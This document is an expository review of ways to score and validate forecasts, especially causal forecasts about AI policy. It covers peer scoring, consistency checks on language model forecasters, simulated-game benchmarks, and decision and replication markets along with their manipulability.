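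Weaver and Prelec (2013), for example, asked people how much of their earnings they would donate to charity. People who knew the question was hypothetical said 77%, while those who had to hand over the money gave 44%. A third group answered the hypothetical question after hearing that honesty would pay, and said 47%. Barrage and Lee (2010) found that this promise had a smaller effect in a vote on giving money to a public good. Support was 81% when the vote was hypothetical, 66% when it was hypothetical but voters heard the promise, and 40% when it was real.

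The promise holds only under certain conditions, such as everyone else being honest. People may also stop believing it if researchers use it often. Specialists in AI policy might read the original paper and discover the conditions. However, John and colleagues (2012) gave psychologists a link to that paper and still saw a slight rise in admissions of questionable research practices.

In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants saw their score after each question but were not promised that honest answers would score better. As the survey went on, they claimed to recognize fewer made-up names. This suggests that people can learn from the scores alone, but recognizing a name is a much simpler task than forecasting.

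The formula can also produce absurd results with experts' real forecasts. Zhou and colleagues (2019) asked experts about future energy prices. For oil in Australia, predicting a rise of 11% to 25%, or of 51% or more, would have earned a high score, but predicting a rise of 26% to 50% would have earned a negative one. Lehmann observes that a forecast in the middle cannot be worse than the forecasts on both sides of it, so the experts' answers must have violated the method's assumptions.

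### Self-resolving markets

Two experiments compared ordinary prediction markets with markets that pay according to their own prices. Slamka and colleagues (2012) divided 78 people among an ordinary market and three alternatives. The first alternative closed at a random time and the second on a fixed date, and both paid their closing price. The third paid the volume-weighted average price over the whole period. All three were slightly less accurate than the ordinary market.

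With about 20 people per market, small differences mean little. A bigger problem is that none of the three alternatives beat chance on yes/no questions, and Lehmann calculates that random guessing would have had a 36% chance of beating even the ordinary market. When traders know almost nothing about the answers, an experiment can't show whether a market design makes good use of knowledge.

Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) avoided this problem by giving the traders evidence. Each person saw their own random draws from an urn and used play money to trade on its share of black balls. A self-resolving market that closed at a random time was as accurate as an ordinary one. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may have traded in the self-resolving market as if it were an ordinary one. The task also took only about ten minutes, which left participants little time to find a profitable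 way to mislead the others.

Neither experiment matches the conditions in the proof by Srinivasan and colleagues, which assumes that the last few forecasters receive a flat fee and that everyone reasons perfectly. Traders who didn't understand the rules could hardly have reasoned perfectly. The urn experiment also gave everyone the same kind of evidence, unlike a market in which one former employee knows how AI companies would respond to a pause.

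### Finding good forecasters in old data

Peer scores may also help an organizer decide whose forecasts to trust. Researchers can test this by calculating peer scores for past tournaments and checking whether the people who scored well were also accurate.

Wang and colleagues (2021) tested five peer-scoring methods, including proxy scoring and Liu and colleagues' surrogate scoring, which corrects for peers' errors. They ranked the forecasters by peer score and combined the forecasts of the top 10%. Lehmann reports that all five methods performed about equally well and slightly improved accuracy in many datasets. They did so even against a demanding benchmark in data from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified superforecasters.

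Atanasov and colleagues (2023) combined ordinary scores on resolved questions with proxy scores on open ones. In two past tournaments, the combination predicted forecasters' final accuracy better than the ordinary scores alone. The proxy scores were very informative in one tournament and barely informative in the other, and Lehmann finds no explanation for the difference. The advantage shrank as more questions resolved, so the method is most useful when forecasters have short records.

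Old data cannot show how people would behave if peer scores determined their pay. *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, by Shnayder and Parkes, has the same limitation. It simulated several methods on three million assessments from edX, an online course provider. Lehmann calls attempts to validate incentives this way "a fruitless exercise", because forecasters in a normal tournament already have a reason to be accurate. That criticism is right about incentives, but it doesn't rule out using peer scores to choose forecasters, because an organizer could pay a flat fee, keep the scores secret, and use them only to decide how much weight each forecast gets.

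### Checking forecasts for contradictions

Another approach checks whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, which requires neither outcomes nor other forecasters. If someone gives a 50% chance that an AI incident will happen and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one number is wrong. A trader could sell a $1 contract on each outcome at those prices, collect $1.10, and pay out $1 whatever happens.

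In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test for AI models. They took a forecasting question, generated others logically related to it, and asked the model each one separately. They scored the answers by the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Their imaginary market charges more for larger bets, so the contradiction above has a score of about 0.01. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but their score is almost six times higher because errors matter more near 0% and 100%.

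The researchers tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, with and without written reasoning. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 based on news articles. All the questions had resolved after the models' training data ended, so they could compare the models' contradictions with their Brier scores. The table shows some of the correlations. A positive number means models with more contradictions were less accurate.

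| Check | What the answers must satisfy | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | P(A and B) fits within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | P(A or B) fits within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

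The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, so its success is unlikely to be luck. Other checks were not very informative, and models that did better on the negation check tended to forecast worse on the news questions. The correlation between consistency and accuracy is partly because stronger models do better on both. Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all the checks together. Paleka and colleagues also caution that they tested few forecasters, and current models are much stronger than those they tested.

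Paleka and colleagues made GPT-4o mini's forecasts more coherent by adjusting them to remove contradictions that one or two checks had found. The new forecasts did better on those checks, but not reliably better on other checks or against the outcomes. A model could pass several checks, including the negation check, by answering 50% to everything. Coherence is therefore more useful for comparing forecasters who are not trying to maximize it than as a basis for paying or training them. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, cites earlier research in which giving more weight to coherent people made combined forecasts more accurate.

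Organizers can use these checks on questions that will not resolve for years. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 of them for questions that resolve by 2028. But the checks would not reveal whether a forecast about a policy is causal. Claude Opus 5 gave a pause a 1.5% chance of passing, and a disaster a 62% chance if the pause passed. If the model also gave a 0.93% chance that both would happen, it would satisfy the conditional check perfectly, but the 62% would be just as misleading.

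### Is the evidence strong enough to use?

Lehmann concludes that it is too early to recommend using peer-scoring methods in science, policy or business. Few of the methods have been tested empirically, and in at least six cases the participants did barely better than random guessers. Many experiments also gave a fixed bonus only to the top scorers. Someone who must finish in the top five to win it may gain by making an unusual forecast, even if a more ordinary one would be closer on average.

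The main obstacle in this account, complexity, may matter less for AI forecasters, because training can push a model towards whatever earns a high score without anyone explaining the formula. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) propose using peer prediction to evaluate and train language models when strong supervision is unavailable. But training could push models towards uninformative agreement if the formula rewards it, much as experience did for the players in Gao and colleagues' game.

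Lehmann's verdict seems right for the Bayesian Truth Serum and self-resolving markets, but somewhat harsh for proxy and reciprocal scoring. The latter two are easier to explain, and in randomized experiments they did better than asking people without rewarding accuracy. An organizer who already has a trusted panel could reasonably try them on questions where forecasters are likely to share the same evidence. But the gain may be smaller with experts than with online volunteers, because many experts care about their reputations and would work hard for a flat fee.

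### From month-ahead questions to unanswerable ones

The questions in Karger and colleagues' experiment made it easy for the reciprocal group to do well. In early June 2021, anyone could look up the current oil price or the latest number of COVID-19 cases, and these were good starting points for forecasting 30 June. A person trying to match the superforecasters would have looked up the same figures as a person trying to be right. The experiment shows that peer scoring can get people to do this research, but it shows little about whether they would report a belief they expected the panel to reject.

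Forecasters asked about a worldwide pause on AI training have no current value to look up and cannot learn from their mistakes. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues say that feedback on accuracy is slow in this subject and that proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved, so their records are weaker evidence of skill here. Participants who know this may also trust the panel less, and their incentive to report honestly depended on that trust.

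Mandal and colleagues (2020) wanted to study peer prediction for long-term forecasts, but their experiment did not test long-term forecasting. Lehmann reports that every group had a larger average error than a random guesser. Mandal and colleagues argued that combining peer prediction with ordinary scoring would suit long-term questions because it made people more engaged, but greater engagement is weak evidence of accuracy.

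Related research suggests that gains on laboratory tasks may shrink on other tasks. Palley and Soll (2019) asked people to predict their peers' forecasts, then used the answers to correct for information everyone shared. According to Lehmann, the correction improved on a simple average when people estimated the bias of a coin from a few flips. It helped less with grocery prices, and for college basketball games it reduced errors by only about 1%.

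A more informative experiment would ask questions that resolve, and would give some forecasters evidence that the rest lack. Researchers could show ten of 100 forecasters a real, unpublished test result for an AI model, then ask everyone how the model will perform in a later public test. They would score five of the informed forecasters with Brier scores and the other five with reciprocal scores. If the unpublished result moved the Brier group's forecasts by 20 percentage points and the reciprocal group's by only 5, peer scoring would have reduced the evidence's effect on forecasts by three-quarters.

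## Experiments in which both branches can be observed

An organizer can score a causal forecast directly if somebody carries out every option. Researchers can copy a simulated world, change the copy and let both versions run. They can also run a randomized trial, which shows the average outcome for a group under each option. AI developers can also train a model twice, once under each option.

### Rerunning a simulated history

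When intelligence agencies review a failure, analysts ask what would have happened if they had double-checked an assumption or considered more hypotheses. The answers often become rules for later work, but little research had measured how often they are right, according to *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up the FOCUS program to fill this gap. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA* gives July 2018 as the planned start.

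One competition used the strategy game Civilization V, with software controlling all the civilizations. Forecasters saw the whole board and the full history of a game, and the organizers asked how it would have gone if something had been different at, say, turn 100. The organizers could then return to that turn, make the change and see the result. In a 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that his team could not use machine learning, read the game's code or run experiments of its own. This put the forecasters in much the same position as analysts studying a real war, who have only the history that happened.

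Some people who knew the game well made poor forecasts, while others who knew less but applied simple statistical rules did reasonably well. Tetlock had more or less assumed that good players would be good forecasters. The interviewer suggested that players may have good intuitions about the best move but poor ones about moves they would never consider. If so, people who run AI companies might similarly misjudge policies that nobody in the industry has tried.

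Public accounts of FOCUS contain few results. IARPA later reported that hundreds of people had made predictions in complex simulations and that the program had improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no accuracy figures. Charles River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum* describes a $4.5 million FOCUS project intended to stop analysts from fixing on a single chain of events, but does not give its findings. *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021) says that research in simulated worlds has reinforced the view that top forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities, but it gives no numbers either.

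*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a 2021 poster by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, describes an IARPA-funded competition in counterfactual forecasting. It does not name FOCUS, but its contract number is two away from that of the Charles River project. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days on one of five simulations, which included the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi. Each team answered 18 questions about three counterfactual scenarios. Members listed at least five causes of each outcome and made a forecast, then discussed their disagreements and revised their forecasts.

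The researchers compared ways of combining the forecasts. The best method included each person's earlier forecast as well as the final one, which reduced the error by 0.0066 compared with a simple average. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about factual outcomes increased the error by 0.0019. These differences are tiny, and it is hard to tell whether they matter without knowing the overall error. Still, they don't support the common plan of choosing forecasters for counterfactual questions by their records on ordinary ones.

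### One change to a saved game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) used a similar design to test AI forecasters. The game was Freeciv, a free relative of Civilization, with simple software controlling the players. The researchers ran each game to turn 60 and wrote a report on it. Their example report has about 300 lines of text and six maps. AI models then used the report to forecast facts about the game between turns 90 and 270, such as how many cities a civilization would have.

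For causal questions, the researchers copied the saved game, made one change to the copy, and played out both versions. The change either switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. That was a large sum, since the richest civilization in the example game had 455 gold at turn 60.

Each model forecast the outcome twice, first without knowing about the change and then after reading about it. The researchers scored both forecasts against what happened in the changed game and called the improvement the *intervention gain*. The average gain was positive for all nine models in both experiments, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

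To test whether the models were only reacting to the word "if", the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, a placebo, a conditional question in which nothing had changed. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.165, close to the 0.169 it got with no condition. With the real change of government, its score was 0.360.

The placebo test shows that Opus 4.5 was responding to the content of the change. But its score of 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to everything, so the result is not evidence of skill. The score alone is not enough to tell whether the model misunderstood what a republic does or whether the changed games were harder to predict.

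The nine models were also poor at forecasting the distant future when nothing had changed. Their average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.287 at 150 turns, then fell slightly to 0.264 at 210. At both longer horizons, answering 50% every time would have scored better. For quantities such as the size of a treasury, the average error was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns as at 30. The models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so they had not simply misread the reports.

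Ten people took part in a pilot with 24 questions about two games. Their averaged forecasts had an error of 0.154, compared with 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly over the five possible answers. The questions were about the normal course of the games, so the pilot provides no evidence about whether people can forecast the effects of an intervention.

### What the intervention gain leaves out

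Suppose b is a model's forecast before it learns of the change, c is its forecast afterwards, and y is 1 if the event happens in the changed game and 0 if it doesn't. With the Brier score, the gain on a yes/no question is

(b − y)² − (c − y)².

This formula does not include the outcome of the unchanged game, so a model can achieve a gain even if it cannot predict the effect of the change at all.

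Suppose a civilization has a 60% chance of holding more than 1,000 gold at turn 120, whether or not it becomes a republic. One model forecasts 30% at first and 50% after reading about the new government. Its expected gain is 0.3² − 0.1², or 0.08, even though its forecasts imply a 20-percentage-point effect that doesn't exist. A second model forecasts 60% both times. Its forecasts are right for both games and correctly imply no effect, but its gain is zero. Models with poor initial forecasts have the most room to improve, which makes the positive gains in Freeciv less impressive.

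Luck is another problem, because the researchers scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game, and two continuations can differ because of chance events unrelated to the change. The average over many questions can still be informative, but a single pair of games is weak evidence about the effect.

### Playing the same future a thousand times

In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a longer paper, also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, in which they reduced the role of luck by replaying each starting point 1,000 times. If an event happens in 300 of the replays, its probability is about 30%, and they can score a forecast against that number instead of a single yes or no.

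One experiment used Starsim, an epidemic simulator, to test causal forecasts. It simulated four outbreaks, each in a region of 5,000 people. AI models read about the first 20 days and forecast how many people would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60, either with no vaccine or with a vaccination campaign on day 21. The vaccine cut the chance of infection from each exposure by 95%. The table shows the average error for 23 models and how strongly accuracy was related to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. An error of 1 corresponds to 200 people at day 40 and 300 at day 60.

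| Share of people vaccinated | Average error | Correlation between ability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |

All 23 models had a lower average error than the 2.86 of a forecast that ignored the vaccine. They were least accurate when few people got the vaccine. At 90% coverage, each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak fades and the forecaster needs to know little else. At 25%, the epidemic may still be growing, and the forecaster has to work out how a partial measure interacts with it, as they would for most realistic AI policies.

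However, in the outbreaks without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the information in the report. The researchers had asked for the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could control it, so the models might do better at higher settings.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that even these scores do not isolate skill at forecasting the effect. Suppose 1,500 more people would catch the disease without the vaccine and 500 with it. A model that forecasts 2,000 and 1,000 gets both totals wrong but correctly predicts that the vaccine prevents 1,000 cases. The researchers ran both versions of each outbreak and collected forecasts for both, so they could also score the difference between a model's two forecasts.

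Replays also produce enough rare events to study. In Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, the researchers picked 940 questions about events with a probability of at most 5%. The events' true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. If an AI forecaster exaggerates small risks this much, its estimates of the probability of a catastrophe with and without a policy could both be far too high, though they might still be lower for the safer option.

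### Right about the direction, wrong about the size

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they told models one true fact about the next 30 turns of a Freeciv game, such as that a civilization had lost three cities. These were conditional forecasts, because nobody had intervened in the game. When the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how much to revise them, and across all 400 cases the revised forecasts were on average no more accurate than the originals.

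Ranking policies correctly and estimating the size of their effects accurately help with different decisions. Suppose three equally expensive programmes for training AI inspectors would raise the share of faults the inspectors find by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points. One forecaster predicts increases of 10, 20 and 30 points, and another predicts 4 for each. The first ranks the programmes correctly and so would lead the government to the best one. The second has a much smaller average error and would be more useful in deciding whether any of the programmes is worth its cost.

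Randomized trials can test both skills. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) asked 208 academics to forecast how 15 different incentives would affect the effort of online workers, whose task was to alternate between two keys as fast as they could. The academics' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of their individual forecasts. As a group, they predicted the amount of effort better than students and online workers, but they were no better at ranking the incentives. More senior or more widely cited academics were no more accurate.

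All the forecasters knew the results for three benchmark payments, which gave them a scale for estimating the other results. Forecasters of AI policy seldom have such a scale, because there have been few comparable policies. They may estimate effect sizes less accurately than the forecasters in the experiment did, even if they rank the options equally well.

The Social Science Prediction Platform collects forecasts of study results before they are known, which allows the same comparison across many subjects. The 2026 test of AI forecasts in economics could also measure both skills, because its questions have numerical scales. A correlation between predicted and actual effects would not be enough on its own, because a forecaster who predicted every effect to be five times its actual size would still have a perfect correlation.

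### Training a model with and without certain data

AI developers can observe both branches of some of their own decisions. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The company said this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

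The 90.5% figure is an estimate of what the new model would have scored if Moonshot had left the material in. Without that estimate, someone who compared only the two released models would see the hacking score rise by 48 points, from the previous Kimi model's 33%, and might conclude that removing the data had achieved nothing.

The drop of 9.5 points is the effect of the data only if Moonshot otherwise trained both versions in the same way, with the same computing power and with neutral text in place of the missing material. If the 90.5% came from an earlier version, other changes may have contributed. Training also involves chance, so two runs on identical data can produce somewhat different scores. Several pairs of runs would show how much scores vary, but they would be very expensive for a model of this size. Developers could make the comparison with small models first, although the effect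 might change with size.

An organizer could ask people to forecast both scores in such a comparison before training begins. The results would arrive within months and would test causal forecasts about AI itself. But they would cover only scores on a hacking test, and the effect on actual attacks would also depend on whether attackers switched to another model or, if they could download this one, trained it on the missing material.

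### From games and trials to national policy

When an 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Tetlock whether skill at forecasting Civilization would carry over to the real world, he called it "the really big question". He said that in both, many causes interact and feed back on one another, some events are almost impossible to reverse, and chance plays a part.

There is some evidence that performance in simulations is related to performance on real-world questions. Lee and colleagues compared their ranking of models with three rankings based on such questions and found correlations of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.37. Much of this could arise because stronger models do better at almost everything. After the researchers adjusted for general ability, the correlations fell to 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none was clearly different from zero.

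Models can make the same mistakes in simulations and on real data. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, when they should have done so at most 25% of the time. With historical records of measles in the United States, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded it 82% of the time. A poor result in a simulation is therefore a reason to distrust a forecaster on similar real questions, but a good result is less informative because the simulation leaves out difficulties found in the real world.

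One such difficulty is that rivals adapt. Lee and colleagues note that Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, so skill at the game may not transfer to worlds with human-like opponents. Suppose a country's restriction on AI training would cut the risk of a major incident from 10% to 7% if everyone else carried on as before. The risk might instead rise to 11% if companies abroad speed up to take advantage, or fall to 5% if other governments copy the rule. A forecaster who has practised only against opponents that follow fixed rules may be good at estimating the 7% but have no experience of predicting the reactions that determine whether the policy helps.

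A related weakness of trials is that they usually measure what happens when some people receive a treatment and the rest of society stays the same, whereas a national policy can change the behaviour of companies, investors and foreign governments at once. Skill at forecasting trials therefore seems most relevant to modest policies that affect many separate organizations, such as training for inspectors, and least relevant to a worldwide pause. According to earlier work reviewed in *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* (2026), assumptions are also most fragile when counterfactuals are extreme.

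Without a way to rerun history, researchers can only measure what experts believe. Scoblic and colleagues estimated how analysts from four schools of thought on relations between the United States and China would change their forecasts if past events had gone differently. They judged that the analysts most in favour of a stronger defence of Taiwan would put the chance of China lashing out militarily within ten years at 39%, or at 32% if Taiwan had prepared better. The 7-point gap is the researchers' estimate of how much these analysts believe better preparation would have reduced the risk, inferred from interviews and published writing. Nobody can check whether that belief is right. The researchers call their method a "silver" standard.

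In *The simulation manifesto*, Lustick and Tetlock (2021) propose a more ambitious use of simulations. They want researchers to build them from social-science theories and replay history many times from different starting points. They argue that planning for rare disasters requires well-calibrated forecasts of what policies would do, and that collecting more data about the past cannot supply these forecasts. The article drew several commentaries, and Tetlock's *Vita* (2025) lists the reply, whose title refers to "experimental history" as a new field with a "slow, painful birth".

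Using a simulation to choose a policy is much harder than using one to test forecasters. A test needs only a complicated world with known answers, so Freeciv is suitable even though it differs from real politics in many ways. A simulation meant to guide a decision about pausing AI training would need the right rules for how companies and governments respond, and experts disagree about those rules. If the designers assume that rivals will race ahead, the pause will fail for that reason however many times the simulation is run, and a forecaster who correctly predicts the failure will have learned only what the designers believe.

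## Decision markets and random audits in use

Outside simulations, nobody can go back and try the option a decision market rejected, so a real market can do well in one respect and badly in another. Its prices are accurate if events priced at 70 cents on the dollar happen about 70% of the time when the bets aren't cancelled. They are causal if the gap between two prices equals the difference the choice itself would make. Even then, people who follow the prices may not make better decisions than they would have without them.

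### A bet on two coins

In 2025 Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, turned a thought experiment from Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* into a public market. As in the original, coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads, coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and coin B's type was revealed a day before trading closed. According to Manifold's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed coin B to about 90%.

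That price is reasonable for the contract. Let P be the price of a $1 contract on coin B, and let c be the chance that the bets are cancelled if B turns out to be the tails coin. In 59% of cases the buyer receives $1. In the other 41%, the buyer gets P back with probability c and otherwise gets nothing. The buyer breaks even when

P = 0.59 + 0.41cP,

which gives

P = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41c).

| Chance of cancellation after bad news (c) | Break-even price of coin B |
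|---|---|
| 0% | 59 cents |
| 4.1% | 60 cents |
| 50% | 74 cents |
| 84% | 90 cents |
| 100% | $1 |

We would expect a price of 90 cents if traders thought they had an 84% chance of getting their money back after bad news. A chance of just over 4% is enough to give the worse coin the higher price.

The formula assumes that Bailey always flips coin B after good news. Hanson allows for mistakes after both good and bad news. If Bailey flips the wrong coin 10% of the time in either case, the break-even price is 93 cents. If Bailey flips it half the time, the news doesn't affect the choice, and the price falls to the unbiased 59 cents.

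The early prices did not reflect the causal effect of flipping each coin, since they put coin B far ahead of coin A, which was more likely to land heads. Anyone who acted on them before the reveal would have chosen badly. But the decision rule worked well, because the market closed after the reveal showed whether B was the heads coin. Flipping B when it is the heads coin and A otherwise gives heads 83.6% of the time, compared with 60% for always flipping A.

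Another user opened derivative markets on the two coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained. The newsletter lists three objections to treating the result as conclusive about decision markets: real traders never know the odds exactly; the test scheduled a revelation about one option just before the decision; and the price alone determined the decision, whereas a government could average several markets or leave the final choice to a council. The first objection is weak, because traders who are unsure of the odds have the same reason to count on a refund. A council would help only if it had no information of its own. The scheduled revelation matters most, and Hanson thinks organizers can avoid it.

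Manifold users played a best-of-seven series of rock, paper, scissors against a user called Tumbles. In each round, Tumbles locked in a move and opened a market for each of Manifold's three options, on whether Manifold would win the series if it played that option. Manifold played the option with the highest price. Tumbles, who knew the locked-in move, could also bet until 12 hours before the end of the round, and so could mislead the other bettors. Manifold won 4–3. Random play would win half of all such series, so this is almost no evidence that the prices helped.

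### A lottery among published experiments

The most careful test of a decision market with a lottery is *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), which covered 41 social science experiments published in the journal PNAS between 2015 and 2018. For each experiment, traders bet on whether a new and usually larger one would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The 162 traders all had doctorates or were studying for one, and each received 100 tokens worth $50 in total. Together they made 4,412 trades over two weeks in November 2021.

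The traders knew in advance that the researchers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in between. Each study in the middle group therefore had a 2 in 17 chance, or about 12%, of being repeated. A correct share paid one token for a study at either end and 17/2, or 8.5, tokens for one of the two drawn at random. Shares in the other 15 paid nothing. A correct share in a middle study was thus worth 2/17 × 8.5, or one token on average, the same as if the researchers had been certain to repeat it. This is the inverse-probability payment from the theory of decision markets, and it was cheap to provide because every study had at least a 12% chance of being repeated.

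| Group | Studies repeated | Average forecast | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prices | 12 | 86.6% | 10 (83%) |
| Lowest prices | 12 | 29.6% | 4 (33%) |
| Random draw from the middle | 2 | – | 0 |

The highest and lowest prices were fairly accurate. The difference between the two groups of 12 is large, but with so few studies the evidence for it is only moderate (p = 0.036), and Holzmeister and colleagues call it "suggestive". Two draws from the 17 studies in the middle are far too few to show whether prices there were accurate, but they gave traders a reason to be honest about all 17.

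Before the market opened, the same traders had answered an unpaid survey about the same studies. Its average forecasts had a Brier score of 0.202 (lower is better), compared with 0.188 for the market and 0.25 for answering 50% every time. This gap between survey and market could easily be chance (p = 0.24), but the market did somewhat better on the average distance between forecast and outcome (p = 0.03). The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.9. Holzmeister and colleagues conclude that a simple poll may be a good substitute when money is short.

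Whether prices estimate causal effects hardly matters here, because repeating an experiment reveals whether a finding holds up without changing it. Suppose a journal had used the market to look for unreliable results. Eight of the 12 studies with the lowest prices failed to replicate, whereas the average price across all 41 implied that about five of 12 chosen at random would fail. The market was usefully better than random choice, but a survey might have been almost as good.

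The value of the forecasts also depended on the definition of success. Holzmeister and colleagues also tested whether each new result fell within the range expected from the original study. Small, imprecise studies pass this test easily because their ranges are wide. Six of the 12 highest-priced studies passed, compared with nine of the 12 lowest-priced. The traders made no mistake, since they had not been forecasting this, but the prices would have misled someone who cared about the size of effects.

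### Pricing 3,000 claims and checking a few

A larger project tested whether the same idea works when checks are much rarer. SCORE, a program funded by the US military research agency DARPA, aimed to estimate the reliability of 3,000 published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) describe the market that was part of SCORE. They expected other teams to repeat about 100 of the studies with newly collected data and about 150 with existing data, so at most one claim in 12 would be checked. In their simplest example, each claim has a 5% chance of being checked, and payments are scaled up to compensate.

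It was harder to keep traders interested because few claims would be checked and results would take about a year. The organizers therefore also awarded monthly prizes for survey forecasts, picking the winners with surrogate scoring rules, which don't require known answers. They noticed more participation after the prizes began, but had no comparison group. In the first round, 218 people made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or fewer than six per claim, while the market run by Holzmeister and colleagues averaged 108 trades per study.

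*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the forecasts with 37 independent replications. Replication Markets classified 73% of them correctly, and it ranked a study that replicated above one that did not about 76% of the time. With 37 cases, the margin of error on the 73% is about 14 percentage points, so the forecasts were probably better than guessing, but perhaps not by much.

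In the repliCATS project, small groups held a structured discussion of each claim and then gave forecasts. Their forecasts ranked studies equally well and classified 68% correctly. These results give little sign that betting beats discussion. Three automated systems, including a market populated by bots, did worse than either. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that none of them could consistently predict which claims would replicate.

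The wider replication effort also shows how hard it is to audit papers truly at random. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports new tests of 274 claims from 164 papers, in which 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers replicated. The researchers had selected papers at random, but which ones they tested also depended on cost, feasibility and whether a suitable researcher was available. Among eligible papers, teams completed replications for 58 of 369 in psychology (16%) but only 15 of 212 in political science (7%).

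Differences like these weaken the incentive to bet on some fields. If an organizer multiplies every payment by the same number, a correct bet on a psychology paper pays, on average, more than twice as much as one on a political science paper, so traders will concentrate on psychology. Paying psychology bets about 6 times the normal amount and political science bets about 14 times would make the average payments equal, but the organizer would have to know each field's rate in advance. A regulator auditing AI products would face the same problem if its inspectors skipped the systems that were hardest to test.

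Tyner and colleagues also applied 13 definitions of a successful replication, which gave success rates from 29% to 75%. Without a precise definition of "replication", forecasters who hold the same beliefs about the research could make very different bets.

### How easily a trader can move a price

Nobody in these scientific markets had much to gain from a false price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested what happens when someone pushes a price for no good reason. In each of 817 markets on Manifold, they placed a bet that immediately raised the price by 5 percentage points, placed one that lowered it by 5 points, or did nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more at 60 days.

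Other traders pushed the prices part of the way back, quickly in the first week and more slowly after that, but the effects were still visible sixty days later. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders and more activity, and where another site had a market on the same question. A follow-up in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

Many economists had expected the effects of such bets on prices to vanish quickly. In an earlier experiment with bets on horse races, they disappeared within about 20 minutes, but the bettors there may have broadly agreed on what the odds should be. On an unusual question, traders may take a price change as a sign that somebody knows something they don't. Rasooly and Rozzi also suggest that their price changes lasted because the bets were small enough to leave the prices looking plausible, so a much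 larger bet might not have a lasting effect.

A lasting shift of even 2 points could reverse a close decision, and causing one can cost very little. In the market run by Holzmeister and colleagues, a trader could move a study from 50% to 55% with about ten tokens, or $5. If 50% was the right figure, the trader could expect to lose about 25 cents of that $5. A trader who spent their entire $50 would have moved the price from 50% to 82%. Other traders can bet against such moves, but they have to notice them and be confident enough to risk their own money.

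### Markets that govern money

In *An Introduction to Futarchy* (2014), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, argued that blockchain-based organizations would be a good place to try decision markets because they can test new forms of governance very quickly. An organization called MetaDAO uses markets to make its decisions, and the blockchain network Optimism ran an experiment in 2025 with markets for awarding grants. Manipulation is a greater danger when prices direct payments such as these grants.

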